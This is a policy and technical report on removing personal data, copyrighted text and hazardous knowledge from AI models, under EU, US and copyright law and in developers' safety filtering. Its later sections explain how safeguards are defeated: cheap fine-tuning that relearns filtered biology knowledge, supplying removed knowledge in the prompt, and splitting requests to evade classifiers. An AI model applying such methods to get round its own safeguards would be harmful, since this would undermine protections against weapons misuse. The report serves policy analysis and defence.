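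She would therefore probably start with Article 21, which lets her object because of her own situation, such as a stalker looking for her address. Article 17 then requires the developer to erase the data unless it has grounds that override hers. Article 17 has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information that might cover the newspaper articles.

Article 11 covers companies that can't tell whose data they hold. If a developer can show that it can't identify the vet's data, her right to erasure doesn't apply until she supplies information that lets the developer identify it. So she has to help draw up the list, and it is unclear what happens to pages that neither side can find.

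The duty is clearest for the corpus, where the developer can delete the listed pages and leave them out of the next training run. Bogen and colleagues say it is still open to debate whether Article 17 also covers the trained model, though machine-learning researchers often assume it does. Bogen and colleagues also think it would be extreme to read the article as requiring a developer to delete a whole model because of one request, since the model has learned from thousands of other people's data.

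The best-known form of the "right to be forgotten" applies to search engines and is a precedent for suppressing outputs. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google should stop showing certain links when someone in the EU searches for a person's name, but it did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data.

### Does a model contain personal data?

If a model contains no personal data, the vet's right to erasure covers the training corpus but not the model. In a July 2024 discussion paper, the data-protection authority of the German state of Hamburg argued that language models store only fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them. It concluded that storing a model does not count as processing personal data, though people could still exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. On this view, even unlawful training would not make it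 unlawful to use the finished model.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, disagreed in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model has to meet two conditions:

- There is only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model.
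- There is only an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Both conditions take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The EDPB has the stronger argument because models can reproduce training passages word for word, even though Hamburg is right that the parameters hold no copy in the ordinary sense. If a model reliably outputs the vet's address because it trained on her staff page, it hardly matters to her how the parameters encode it.

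But the EDPB's test is hard to apply. It sets no number for "insignificant", and the likelihood of extraction depends on how hard people try. Extracting even the easiest of the texts that Hayes and colleagues detected would probably have taken more than 200,000 attempts, which no ordinary user would make but someone with a script might. And failing to extract data doesn't show that it is absent, as the work on relearning made clear.

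Whether a model counts as anonymous could also depend on how the developer releases it. Suppose an edit stops a model from giving out the vet's address, but an hour of fine-tuning brings the address back. Fine-tuning is not a means available to users who can only send the model questions. But if the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can fine-tune the model, and the case for calling it anonymous is much weaker.

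Differentially private training, which Google used for VaultGemma, is probably the best technical way to achieve anonymity, although it makes a model much less capable. Removing duplicates from the training data also helps, but offers no guarantee.

Neither view handles invented data well. ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen probably did not appear in any document, so an extraction test that looks for training data would miss it. The GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate, which bears on what ChatGPT tells people about him.

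### What regulators may order

The GDPR allows authorities to fine a company, restrict or ban its use of data, and order erasure. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, if a developer trained an AI model on personal data unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase the part of the dataset concerned. Where that is impossible, the authority may order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if this is proportionate. The opinion also tells authorities to consider whether the developer could correct the violation in another way, such as by retraining.

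A developer that can't separate the unlawful data from the rest is therefore not necessarily safe, because the lack of a list could justify a broader order. In practice, proportionality would protect many developers, since an authority would find it hard to justify destroying a widely used model over a few web pages. Such an order is more likely when a large share of the training data was unlawful.

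If a model trained unlawfully still contains personal data, the EDPB wants authorities to consider whether the original violation also makes deploying it unlawful. It expects any other company that deploys the model to have checked how the developer trained it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its use, which gives developers a strong reason to claim anonymity and authorities a strong reason to ask for evidence.

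Ireland's regulator is especially important because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) covers its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. This supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Companies discuss a product with the regulator before they start to process data, so the regulator can influence the design and identify serious risks before the European launch. Early discussion is useful because a developer can exclude sources and filter documents only before training, but it does less for people whose data is already in a finished model.

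### Draft guidelines on web scraping

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) are a draft that it put out for public consultation from 8 July to 30 October 2026. They apply to private companies that scrape websites to train models, hire someone else to do it, or reuse a dataset that another organisation scraped.

Most of the measures the guidelines suggest apply to the training corpus. Before collecting data, a developer could define precise collection criteria, consider using synthetic data, and exclude websites that typically contain certain kinds of data or that clearly object to scraping. After collection, it could filter the text for recognisable patterns and anonymise personal data, or pseudonymise it by replacing names and similar details with codes. The guidelines also mention measures to limit what the model memorises and regurgitates.

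A pattern filter would catch an email address or phone number on the vet's staff page, because these have a fixed form, but it would miss "my sister the vet" on her brother's blog. Pseudonymising the newspaper articles would remove her name, but a reader or a capable model might still identify her from the town and the story.

Developers would also have to tell people what they are doing. According to *Caught in the web*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, a developer excused from contacting people individually must publish detailed information on its website, including details of its crawler (the software that collects the pages) and as full a list of sources as possible. The list would help the vet find out whether a developer scraped the directory sites, but she would have to know that it exists and check each developer's list.

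#### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

The GDPR has stricter rules for "special categories" of data, such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Using such data is illegal unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. If a man's holiday blog mentions that his sister packed her insulin, that is health data about her. One exception covers information that a person has clearly made public herself, but in this case her brother published it.

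Large-scale web scraping will collect sensitive data. To avoid concluding that all such scraping is illegal, the EDPB drew on *GC and Others*, in which the Court of Justice applied the prohibition on processing sensitive data to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons describes the conditions for extending this to AI. The scraping must resemble a search engine's work in relevant ways. The sensitive data must be incidental and residual, and the developer must not intend to collect it. It must also be difficult or impossible to assess whether and how far the processing includes such data.

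Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a critique from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, argues that the comparison fails. The Court could be flexible with search engines because they can verifiably remove a result for one person on request. The EDPB's draft accepts that a developer can't really delete personal data from a trained model today, and output filters only hide it.

This objection is strong but slightly overstated. A search engine that removes a link also only hides the page, which stays on the web and can still be found through other searches. The difference is that the vet can check that the link is gone by searching for her own name. A chatbot might refuse one question about her and answer a reworded one, and she can't try every wording.

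Privacy World also complains that the draft requires developers to know what they are collecting, although the draft says that they often can't when scraping is untargeted. It argues that this leaves a duty to keep good records of the sources developers excluded, the filters they applied and the requests they honoured. It thinks the EDPB should openly call this a standard of diligence, because meeting it doesn't show that the effect on people is any smaller. Such a standard is technically hard to avoid, since even retraining can be verified only by checking the procedure. But the EDPB could require developers to measure how well the procedure worked, for instance by reporting a filter's recall on a sample of ordinary web pages.

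### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments it proposed in November 2025, would put a rule for leftover sensitive data into the GDPR itself. The wording is in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February. It would permit the use of sensitive data in developing and operating AI if the developer does the following:

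1. It takes appropriate measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing such data.
2. If it nevertheless identifies sensitive data in a training dataset or in the model, it removes the data.
3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it must without undue delay effectively protect the data from being used for outputs, disclosed or made available to others.

The draft's example of disproportionate effort is having to re-engineer a model that has memorised the data. In this report's terms, step 2 calls for removal, and step 3 accepts suppression when removal would take disproportionate effort.

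If the developer found the blog post, it could easily delete the post from the corpus, so step 3 would matter mainly for the model. The developer would delete the post, block any answer about the vet's diabetes, and train the next model without the post. That result is reasonable and about as much as current methods can deliver.

But developers must remove the data only once they identify it. The first step is meant to stop them from avoiding this duty by not looking, so much depends on which measures authorities consider appropriate. A classifier for medical language would probably catch a page about living with diabetes, but it could easily miss one mention of insulin in a story about a beach.

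Step 3 also has problems. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a system that blocks certain information may have to keep a copy of it to recognise it, so the developer could end up with a file that lists the vet's name next to her illness. An output filter also doesn't protect a model that anyone can download. If the parameters encode her diabetes in a recoverable form, publishing them arguably makes the data available to third parties, which step 3 forbids. Developers of open models might therefore have to remove data that developers of closed models could merely suppress.

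The exception is also limited to sensitive data. The vet's home address is not in a special category, so the general rules would still apply to it, and it is unsettled whether one of those rules, Article 17, applies to the model.

#### Objections

The digital-rights network EDRi argues in *Beyond Simplification* (2026) that the Omnibus goes far beyond simplification and weakens core protections, including those for sensitive data. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected to an exception for one technology because the GDPR is supposed to apply to all technologies equally.

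In April, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, responded to such concerns by proposing to limit the exception to "incidental and residual" sensitive data, meaning data the developer never intended to process (*Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). This would stop a company from deliberately building a health dataset and then claiming that the data is too difficult to remove.

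*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds a structural mismatch between the right to erasure and the way models learn. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project. The right to erasure assumes operations that a company can identify and reverse, whereas models spread what they learn across their parameters. The paper concludes that developers must build compliance into the design and should apply "avoid, remove, protect" throughout a model's life. Technical evidence supports this conclusion, because methods such as SISA and SGTM work only if the developer adopts them before or during training.

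Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, published a 78-page warning about AI training in October. According to *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) by Lawgent, the firm that commissioned the warning, he thinks the GDPR already strictly limits AI-based automated decisions. He criticises existing exceptions in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, for weakening the rules on sensitive data where people need them most. He objects most strongly to a part of the Omnibus that would have changed the definition of personal data. He welcomes its withdrawal but warns that attempts to revive it continue, and that the change would fundamentally undermine data protection in the EU.

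The definition of personal data matters because the right to erasure covers only personal data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the Council has kept the definition but added an article under which pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that can't identify the people in it. If a company bought veterinary clients' records with the names replaced by codes, it might then have no obligations to those clients under data-protection law. Yet Staab and colleagues found that language models can infer personal details from small clues, so whether a developer "can't identify" someone may depend on how good its own model is.

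#### Where the proposal stands

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and the two sides must then negotiate.

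According to Cornelißen, the October text still allows sensitive data to remain in a training corpus only as an incidental residue. Developers must delete any they find or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. "Impossible" may be a loose summary of "disproportionate effort", but a strict reading would leave developers almost no excuse for keeping the data, because retraining is nearly always technically possible.

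The October text also includes a new Article 88bis, which expressly allows developers to rely on legitimate interest for AI. The Council's presidency had proposed dropping this idea in April, arguing that data-protection authorities had already confirmed that developers could do so and that a new article would add nothing. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the article a "digital expropriation of Europeans" and argues that the safeguards it mentions would apply anyway. Cornelißen considers it less drastic, since a company must still weigh its interests against those of the people affected, who can still object.

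In either case, the right to object would become more important because training would not depend on consent. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* considers this right largely theoretical once data is in a trained model, since there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, warned in *Digital Regulation* that companies would struggle to honour the unconditional right to object in the Commission's version. An objection made before training would be much easier to honour, but the vet would have to know about the training in advance.

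A separate amendment with a similar name, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is already in force. It changed the AI Act in July 2026 and includes its own rule on sensitive data. As CERRE explains, the rule lets companies use such data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. It concerns data that a company uses deliberately, and does not authorize leaving sensitive data in a training corpus.

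### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but its consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has ordered companies to destroy models. In 2019, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from Facebook users, to delete the data and any algorithms that came from it. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum had to delete the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. The company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

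Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. It avoids the problem of incomplete lists because the FTC needs to know only that the company used the data to develop the model, not what each photo contributed or whether an edit removed that contribution. The company can then train a new model on lawfully obtained data, which amounts to retraining without the forget set.

These companies had specialised models and fairly clear records of whose data they had used. If the FTC applied the same remedy to a general-purpose language model, it would destroy something that had learned mostly from lawful data. The remedy could also miss a second model that the company had trained on the first model's text output. Some traits may have passed to the second model invisibly, and the FTC and the company could argue about whether the company had developed it from the unlawful data.

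California comes closest to answering whether a model can contain personal data, the question that divides Hamburg and the EDPB. A 2024 amendment to its privacy law, in effect since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it. The test therefore depends on what a system can do, much as the EDPB's does. It is less clear whether a model behind an output filter is still "capable". I think it should count as capable if users can get around the filter with a little rewording.

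Even so, the law might not help a Californian in the vet's position. Its right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and its definition of personal information excludes much that is publicly available. Her conversations with a chatbot would qualify for deletion more easily than a staff page or newspaper article that the developer had scraped.

A business has 45 days to respond to a deletion request, or 90 with an extension. That is enough time to delete records from a database, but a developer could hardly retrain a large model for every request. Bogen and colleagues suggest that developers could collect requests and honour them together in periodic retraining. They also note that deletion laws usually cover a concrete set of data, such as the data in a user's account, whereas training corpora are seldom organised by person.

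California's regulators also treat an inference about someone as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile. If a system infers that someone has diabetes and saves that conclusion, the developer can find and delete the record. If the model could draw the same conclusion when asked but hasn't saved it, there is no record to delete, and Bogen and colleagues think suppressing the output may be more appropriate.

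### Copyright

Copyright protects an author's expression, but not facts or ideas. This makes protected text easier to list, because a novelist knows exactly which text is hers. But developers might copy her text when they build the corpus, when they train the model, and when the model produces output, and the law treats these stages differently.

#### Which works go into the corpus

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not opted out. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. This duty applies to the training corpus, and a developer can meet it by excluding websites that carry an opt-out. But a novel on an excluded website may also be on a pirate site that carries no opt-out, and reviews or fan pages may quote long passages from it.

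The EDPB's draft guidelines also make copyright relevant to data protection. In one example, a developer's legitimate interest depends partly on excluding copyrighted content and respecting opt-outs. Privacy World objects that data-protection authorities lack both the power and the evidence to decide whether a scraper has infringed copyright.

In the United States, whether training is legal depends on fair use, a defence that courts assess case by case. Bogen and colleagues report that in the most similar earlier cases, courts accepted intermediate copies that a company had made to produce something new. How the developer obtained the works also matters. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and to destroy pirated book files it had downloaded. The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete or alter its models.

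#### What a model may produce

An output can infringe copyright if it is "substantially similar" to a protected work. Bogen and colleagues explain that courts have no formula for this, so a developer can't write a program that identifies every infringing output. A filter that recognises one drawing of Mickey Mouse may miss another, and a broader filter would also block lawful parodies and other cartoon mice.

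Removing works from the corpus doesn't solve the problem either, as the Mickey Mouse example from CommonCanvas showed. Removal can also be too broad, because it prevents lawful uses of a work as well as infringing ones.

Independent creation is a defence to a claim of copying in US law. Bogen and colleagues argue that a developer can't establish it by training a model without the novelist's book and showing that this model produces much the same passage. Other pages in the corpus may contain copies or adaptations of her book, and the model could have learned the passage from those. In the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues, near-copies often led the model to reproduce text that had been removed.

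The novelist has a similar difficulty. If a model retrained without her book doesn't produce her passage, that doesn't prove the book was the cause, because even two models trained on the same corpus can give different answers to the same prompt. She would need many retrained models to make a convincing comparison, and only the developer could train them.

#### Do the parameters contain copies?

In November 2025, two European courts ruled within a week of each other on whether a model contains copies of its training data, and they reached different answers. In London, the High Court decided the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought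 into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of parameters, could be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because it did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures and never had.

In Munich, the collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in reply to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific training data and only reflect what they have learned from the whole dataset. The regional court held that the lyrics were present in the models' parameters and could be reproduced from them, that this counted as copying, and that the exception for text and data mining didn't cover it. It also held that the outputs infringed copyright and that OpenAI, not the users who wrote the prompts, was responsible for them.

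The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different legal provisions to different evidence. The Munich court had long, distinctive texts that the model reproduced almost intact, and it ruled out coincidence. The London court had evidence that the model did not store the pictures. A language model that reproduces a song and an image generator that has learned a general style from millions of photographs may well differ in what they contain. But the courts also used different tests. The Munich court treated reproducible output as proof of a copy in the parameters, which is close to the EDPB's approach to personal data, while the London judge asked what the model file stored.

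The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. The Munich judgment was not final when the court announced it, and other courts don't have to follow either decision.

On the London view, a rights holder can't object to parameters that store no copy, so the developer needs to deal only with the corpus and the outputs. On the Munich view, a filter that blocks the lyrics isn't enough, because the copy remains in the model. The developer would have to license the lyrics, retrain without them, or edit the model until it can no longer reproduce them.

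Lyrics are among the easier cases for retraining, since GEMA can supply the exact words and a text search can find most of the copies. The search would need loose matching to catch misheard lines and different spellings. Editing the model would be faster but legally uncertain. The court inferred the copy from the model's answers to simple prompts, so an edited model that fails to recite the song might appear to contain no copy. If brief fine-tuning then made the model recite the song again, GEMA could reasonably argue that the copy had been there all along.

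### Duties, methods and gaps

| Duty | Where it falls | Method that could meet it | Gap when the data can't be listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR | Corpus; for parameters, disputed | Delete the listed pages and retrain, or leave them out of the next model | Pages that nobody has found stay in the corpus and shape the next model |
| EDPB's test for an anonymous model | Parameters and outputs | Remove duplicates, train with differential privacy, and test for extraction | Testers look only for data they think of, and models can still learn facts that many documents repeat |
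| Erasure orders under the GDPR | Corpus, and in serious cases parameters | Delete the unlawful data and retrain | The order may cover the whole dataset or model |
| EDPB's draft scraping guidelines | Mostly the corpus | Exclude sources, filter for patterns, pseudonymise | Filters miss personal details in ordinary prose |
| Sensitive data under the Digital Omnibus (not yet law) | Corpus and parameters; outputs if removal is too difficult | Filter, delete what is found, and otherwise block it | The duty to remove doesn't cover data that the developer never identifies |
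| FTC deletion orders | Data and parameters | Delete the model and train a new one on lawful data | Small, if records show which models used the data |
| Deletion under California's privacy law | Data collected from the consumer, including in AI systems that can output it | Delete account data and retrain periodically | The right may not cover scraped public pages at all |
| EU copyright opt-outs | Corpus | Exclude websites that have opted out | Copies on other websites may carry no opt-out |
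| No infringing outputs | Outputs | Filter outputs | No program can recognise every substantially similar work |
| No copies in the parameters (Munich ruling) | Parameters | Retrain after removing the text with a loose matching rule | Altered copies and long quotations can teach the model the same text |

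## What safety policies ask of removal

The vet and GEMA object to the use of particular pages and songs. A safety team instead asks the developer to remove an ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, which the developer can't do just by working through a list of records.

Deleting every dangerous document may be unnecessary. If a small model learns almost nothing from a paper on virus engineering, the developer can keep the paper in the training data. The vet's page, by contrast, would have to be removed however little the model had learned from it. Deletion may also be insufficient. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that harmful abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless knowledge, as when a model builds a security exploit from basic programming concepts. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning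 because the developer has specific data points to remove. For abilities, they expect developers to redefine the target repeatedly as they discover new ways for the ability to appear.

The retraining baseline is therefore the wrong standard for safety, and only testing what people can do with a model shows whether it is dangerous.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code a voluntary tool and a minimum standard.

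Developers who sign the code commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how they release the model. Such pressure includes fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). "Filtering and cleaning training data" is the first of the code's eight examples of safeguards. The code illustrates it with data that could give a model bad tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. It doesn't mention hazardous science there. A developer could comply without filtering any biology data if its other safeguards were robust enough.

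Before putting a model on the market, a developer that relies on a filter must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining how each safeguard, including the filter, meets the robustness requirement and what its limitations are. The report must also give the conditions under which the developer's case for the model would no longer hold. I think an adequate report on a filter would include its recall on ordinary web pages and the result of a relearning attack, but the code doesn't specifically require either.

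The report must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out as much of the model's ability as they can. The comparison is easy for an output classifier, which the developer can switch off. But to measure what a training filter achieved, the developer would have to train a second model without it.

### What developers say about their filters

Developers' own safety frameworks also set limits on model capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability. Developers publish very little about removing hazardous material from the training corpus.

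The most specific statement is in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download. OpenAI used the filters it had built for GPT-4o to screen the models' training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a companion paper, adds that OpenAI cut its use of several biology datasets by about half. The model card doesn't give the number of documents removed, the filters' error rates or the score of an unfiltered model, so outsiders can't tell how effective the filtering was.

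OpenAI based its case for releasing the models on a different test. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and its safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level. The test is better evidence than a description of the filter because it measures what the model can do after an attack, but it doesn't show whether the filter contributed to the result.

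OpenAI's statements about models it keeps on its own servers are vaguer. Its system card for GPT-5 (2025) mentions "rigorous filtering" to reduce risks, and classifiers that help keep out harmful content such as sexual material involving minors. The data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives only one purpose for filtering, which is to reduce personal information.

The AI Act also requires developers to publish a form about their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Developers must also explain on the form how they remove illegal content, and OpenAI answers that its measures "may include" keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers. The form has no question about the material that worries safety teams most, such as virology papers, because that material is normally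 legal.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) mentions "deduplication and classification" without explaining what the classifiers look for. The company had published more about an earlier experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models with and without a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On the hazardous questions of the WMDP benchmark, the filter lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The share of above-chance performance that it removed was

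(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

so two-thirds remained. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

The experiment also suggests that a classifier's test score may not predict how well a filter works. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested their classifiers on artificial ones written by Claude. The best classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But when they added it to the filter as a second stage, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained with no filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. They left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

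Developers have some reason to be discreet, since an attacker could use a list of removed topics to work out which papers to look for. But I don't see how publishing the amount of text removed, or a filter's recall, would help an attacker much.

### The premises of a safety claim

Suppose a developer publishes a model's parameters and claims that the model lacks hazardous knowledge X, such as a method for making a virus more infectious, because a filter removed X from the corpus. Developers do argue this way. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, they have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing a model openly. The claim needs four premises:

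| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| The documents that the filter missed are too few to teach X | Supported in research models, untested in the largest released ones |
| The model can't infer X from the remaining documents | Refuted for some abilities, untested for most |
| Nobody can simply supply X in the prompt | Refuted |
| Relearning X costs more than an attacker can spend | Refuted for computation, untested for the cost of finding hazardous text |

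The best evidence for the first premise is that the filtered models O'Brien and colleagues trained scored near chance. Developers haven't published a comparable test of a large released model, which would probably learn more from each document the filter missed.

Models can infer some things from scattered hints, as the experiment with the unnamed city showed, and there is now similar evidence from biology. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. Biologists use such models to predict how mutations affect a protein. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data, and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of mutations.

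In the largest model, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered this correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for others. But from the smallest filtered model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins still rose by 0.071, compared with 0.196 for the unfiltered models. The filtered models therefore improved about a third as much without any labelled viral proteins in their training data, though the data still included close non-viral relatives of some viral proteins.

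The filter's effect also varied greatly between virus families. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The filtered model may have inferred the missing information about influenza, or the unfiltered model may have learned little about it. Either way, a developer who makes a claim about a particular ability has to test that ability, because the average over a whole subject can fall even when the filter didn't affect that ability.

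#### What relearning costs

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had removed. The most expensive recovery, for the three-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. This fine-tuning took less than half a percent of the computation of the original training, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The cost rises with model size, but from a very low level.

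They also estimate the cost of reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter. The four fine-tuning runs took a total of 17 hours on two chips, so a single attack would take about 10 chip-hours and cost around $50. When O'Brien and colleagues published their results, a University of Oxford press release (2025) quoted one of them, Stephen Casper, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim was too strong, since even an amateur could afford the computation.

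The $50 estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. An attacker can get viral protein sequences from public databases, but practical instructions for making a weapon are probably much harder to collect. The claim that relearning is too expensive therefore depends almost entirely on how rare the hazardous material is, and nobody seems to have measured what it would cost a real attacker to assemble it.

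### Knowledge returned through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that removal can't control what a model does, even if it is perfect. They set aside privacy and consider only a developer who wants to stop a model from performing some task. No unlearning method can do better than a model that never saw the unwanted knowledge. But language models can learn from their prompts, so a user can explain the missing knowledge and get the original behaviour back. If M is the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning and x a forbidden question, then for some prompt

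M̂(prompt + x) ≈ M(x)

Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger completely, a user can tell the model that some animal is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about it as before. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove the concept of stripes or cats, which would damage the model's knowledge of permitted animals such as zebras and cats. Similarly, a developer could delete every mention of bombs, but a user could describe a substance with the right properties under another name and let the model work out a recipe from its knowledge of chemistry.

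The argument is sound as an objection to guarantees, and O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in practice when they gave filtered models hazardous abstracts. How much the weakness matters depends on how much the user has to supply. One sentence is enough to describe a tiger, but someone who wants a laboratory procedure may have to paste in most of it, and then the model adds less to what they already have. However, a model with a search tool may find the missing part by itself, which makes the problem worse for today's models than it was in 2024.

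Defenders of removal usually reply that it still makes attacks harder and can serve as one layer of protection among several. O'Brien and colleagues defend filtering this way. On a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, filtering can also help the developer's classifiers detect attacks. An attacker may have to put hazardous text into the prompt, where the classifiers can detect it, whereas an unfiltered model might need only a short, innocent-looking question. Shumailov and colleagues agree that developers need such classifiers but expect them to be imperfect, because an attacker can split a request into harmless parts. An attacker can also learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing.

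Even if the classifiers work well, a developer has a reason to filter the corpus too, because nobody can accidentally switch off the effect of a training filter. Classifiers protect a model only while they are running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not cover those conversations for 11 months.

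### Defenders need the same knowledge

Removal also takes knowledge away from people who would use it well. A security engineer needs to know how an attack on a program works to stop it. Barez and colleagues add that removing knowledge of a type of security flaw may lead a model to write code that contains it. Removal can also make a model worse at recognising dangerous requests, as the experiments with medical text showed for document filtering.

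The objection seems stronger for cybersecurity than for biological weapons. Many programmers need to understand software flaws, and attackers use much the same facts. Far fewer people need to know how to make a virus more infectious, so removing that knowledge from a general chatbot would inconvenience only some specialists.

Barez and colleagues suggest controlling who can use the knowledge, and Anthropic does this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same parameters. Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 was at first available only to vetted partners that defend critical software. Anthropic describes the two as equivalent except where the safety classifiers intervene. This kind of suppression lets defenders keep the knowledge, but anyone who stole the parameters would have it too. A removable module for each subject, as in GRAM,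 could serve both defenders and the public with less risk, though researchers have tested that only on much smaller models.

### Hosted models and released parameters

The developer of a hosted model can monitor how people use it and respond. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked users whose work could support the development of biological weapons. A developer can also update its classifiers for all users on the same day it discovers a new kind of attack. Because of these measures, a failure of removal in a hosted model is serious but correctable.

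None of these safeguards work once people have downloaded the parameters. They can leave out the classifiers, fine-tune away the refusals and enter any prompt unmonitored. OpenAI acknowledges that after release it can't add safeguards or revoke access. The European Commission's code lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the steps a developer should take if the risk becomes unacceptable, but a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

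Filtering therefore matters most for released models, where it is one of the few safeguards that stays with the parameters and holds up better than refusal training or unlearning. But attackers also have the best conditions with released models, since they get unlimited attempts and full access to the model's internal activity. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* warns that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biology models, where common techniques can recover it.

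A developer who can't show that X is out of reach might still argue that releasing the model makes little difference. OpenAI argued this for gpt-oss after finding that, on most biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer compares its model with the most dangerous one already available, each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last, and no developer will have to show that its filter worked.
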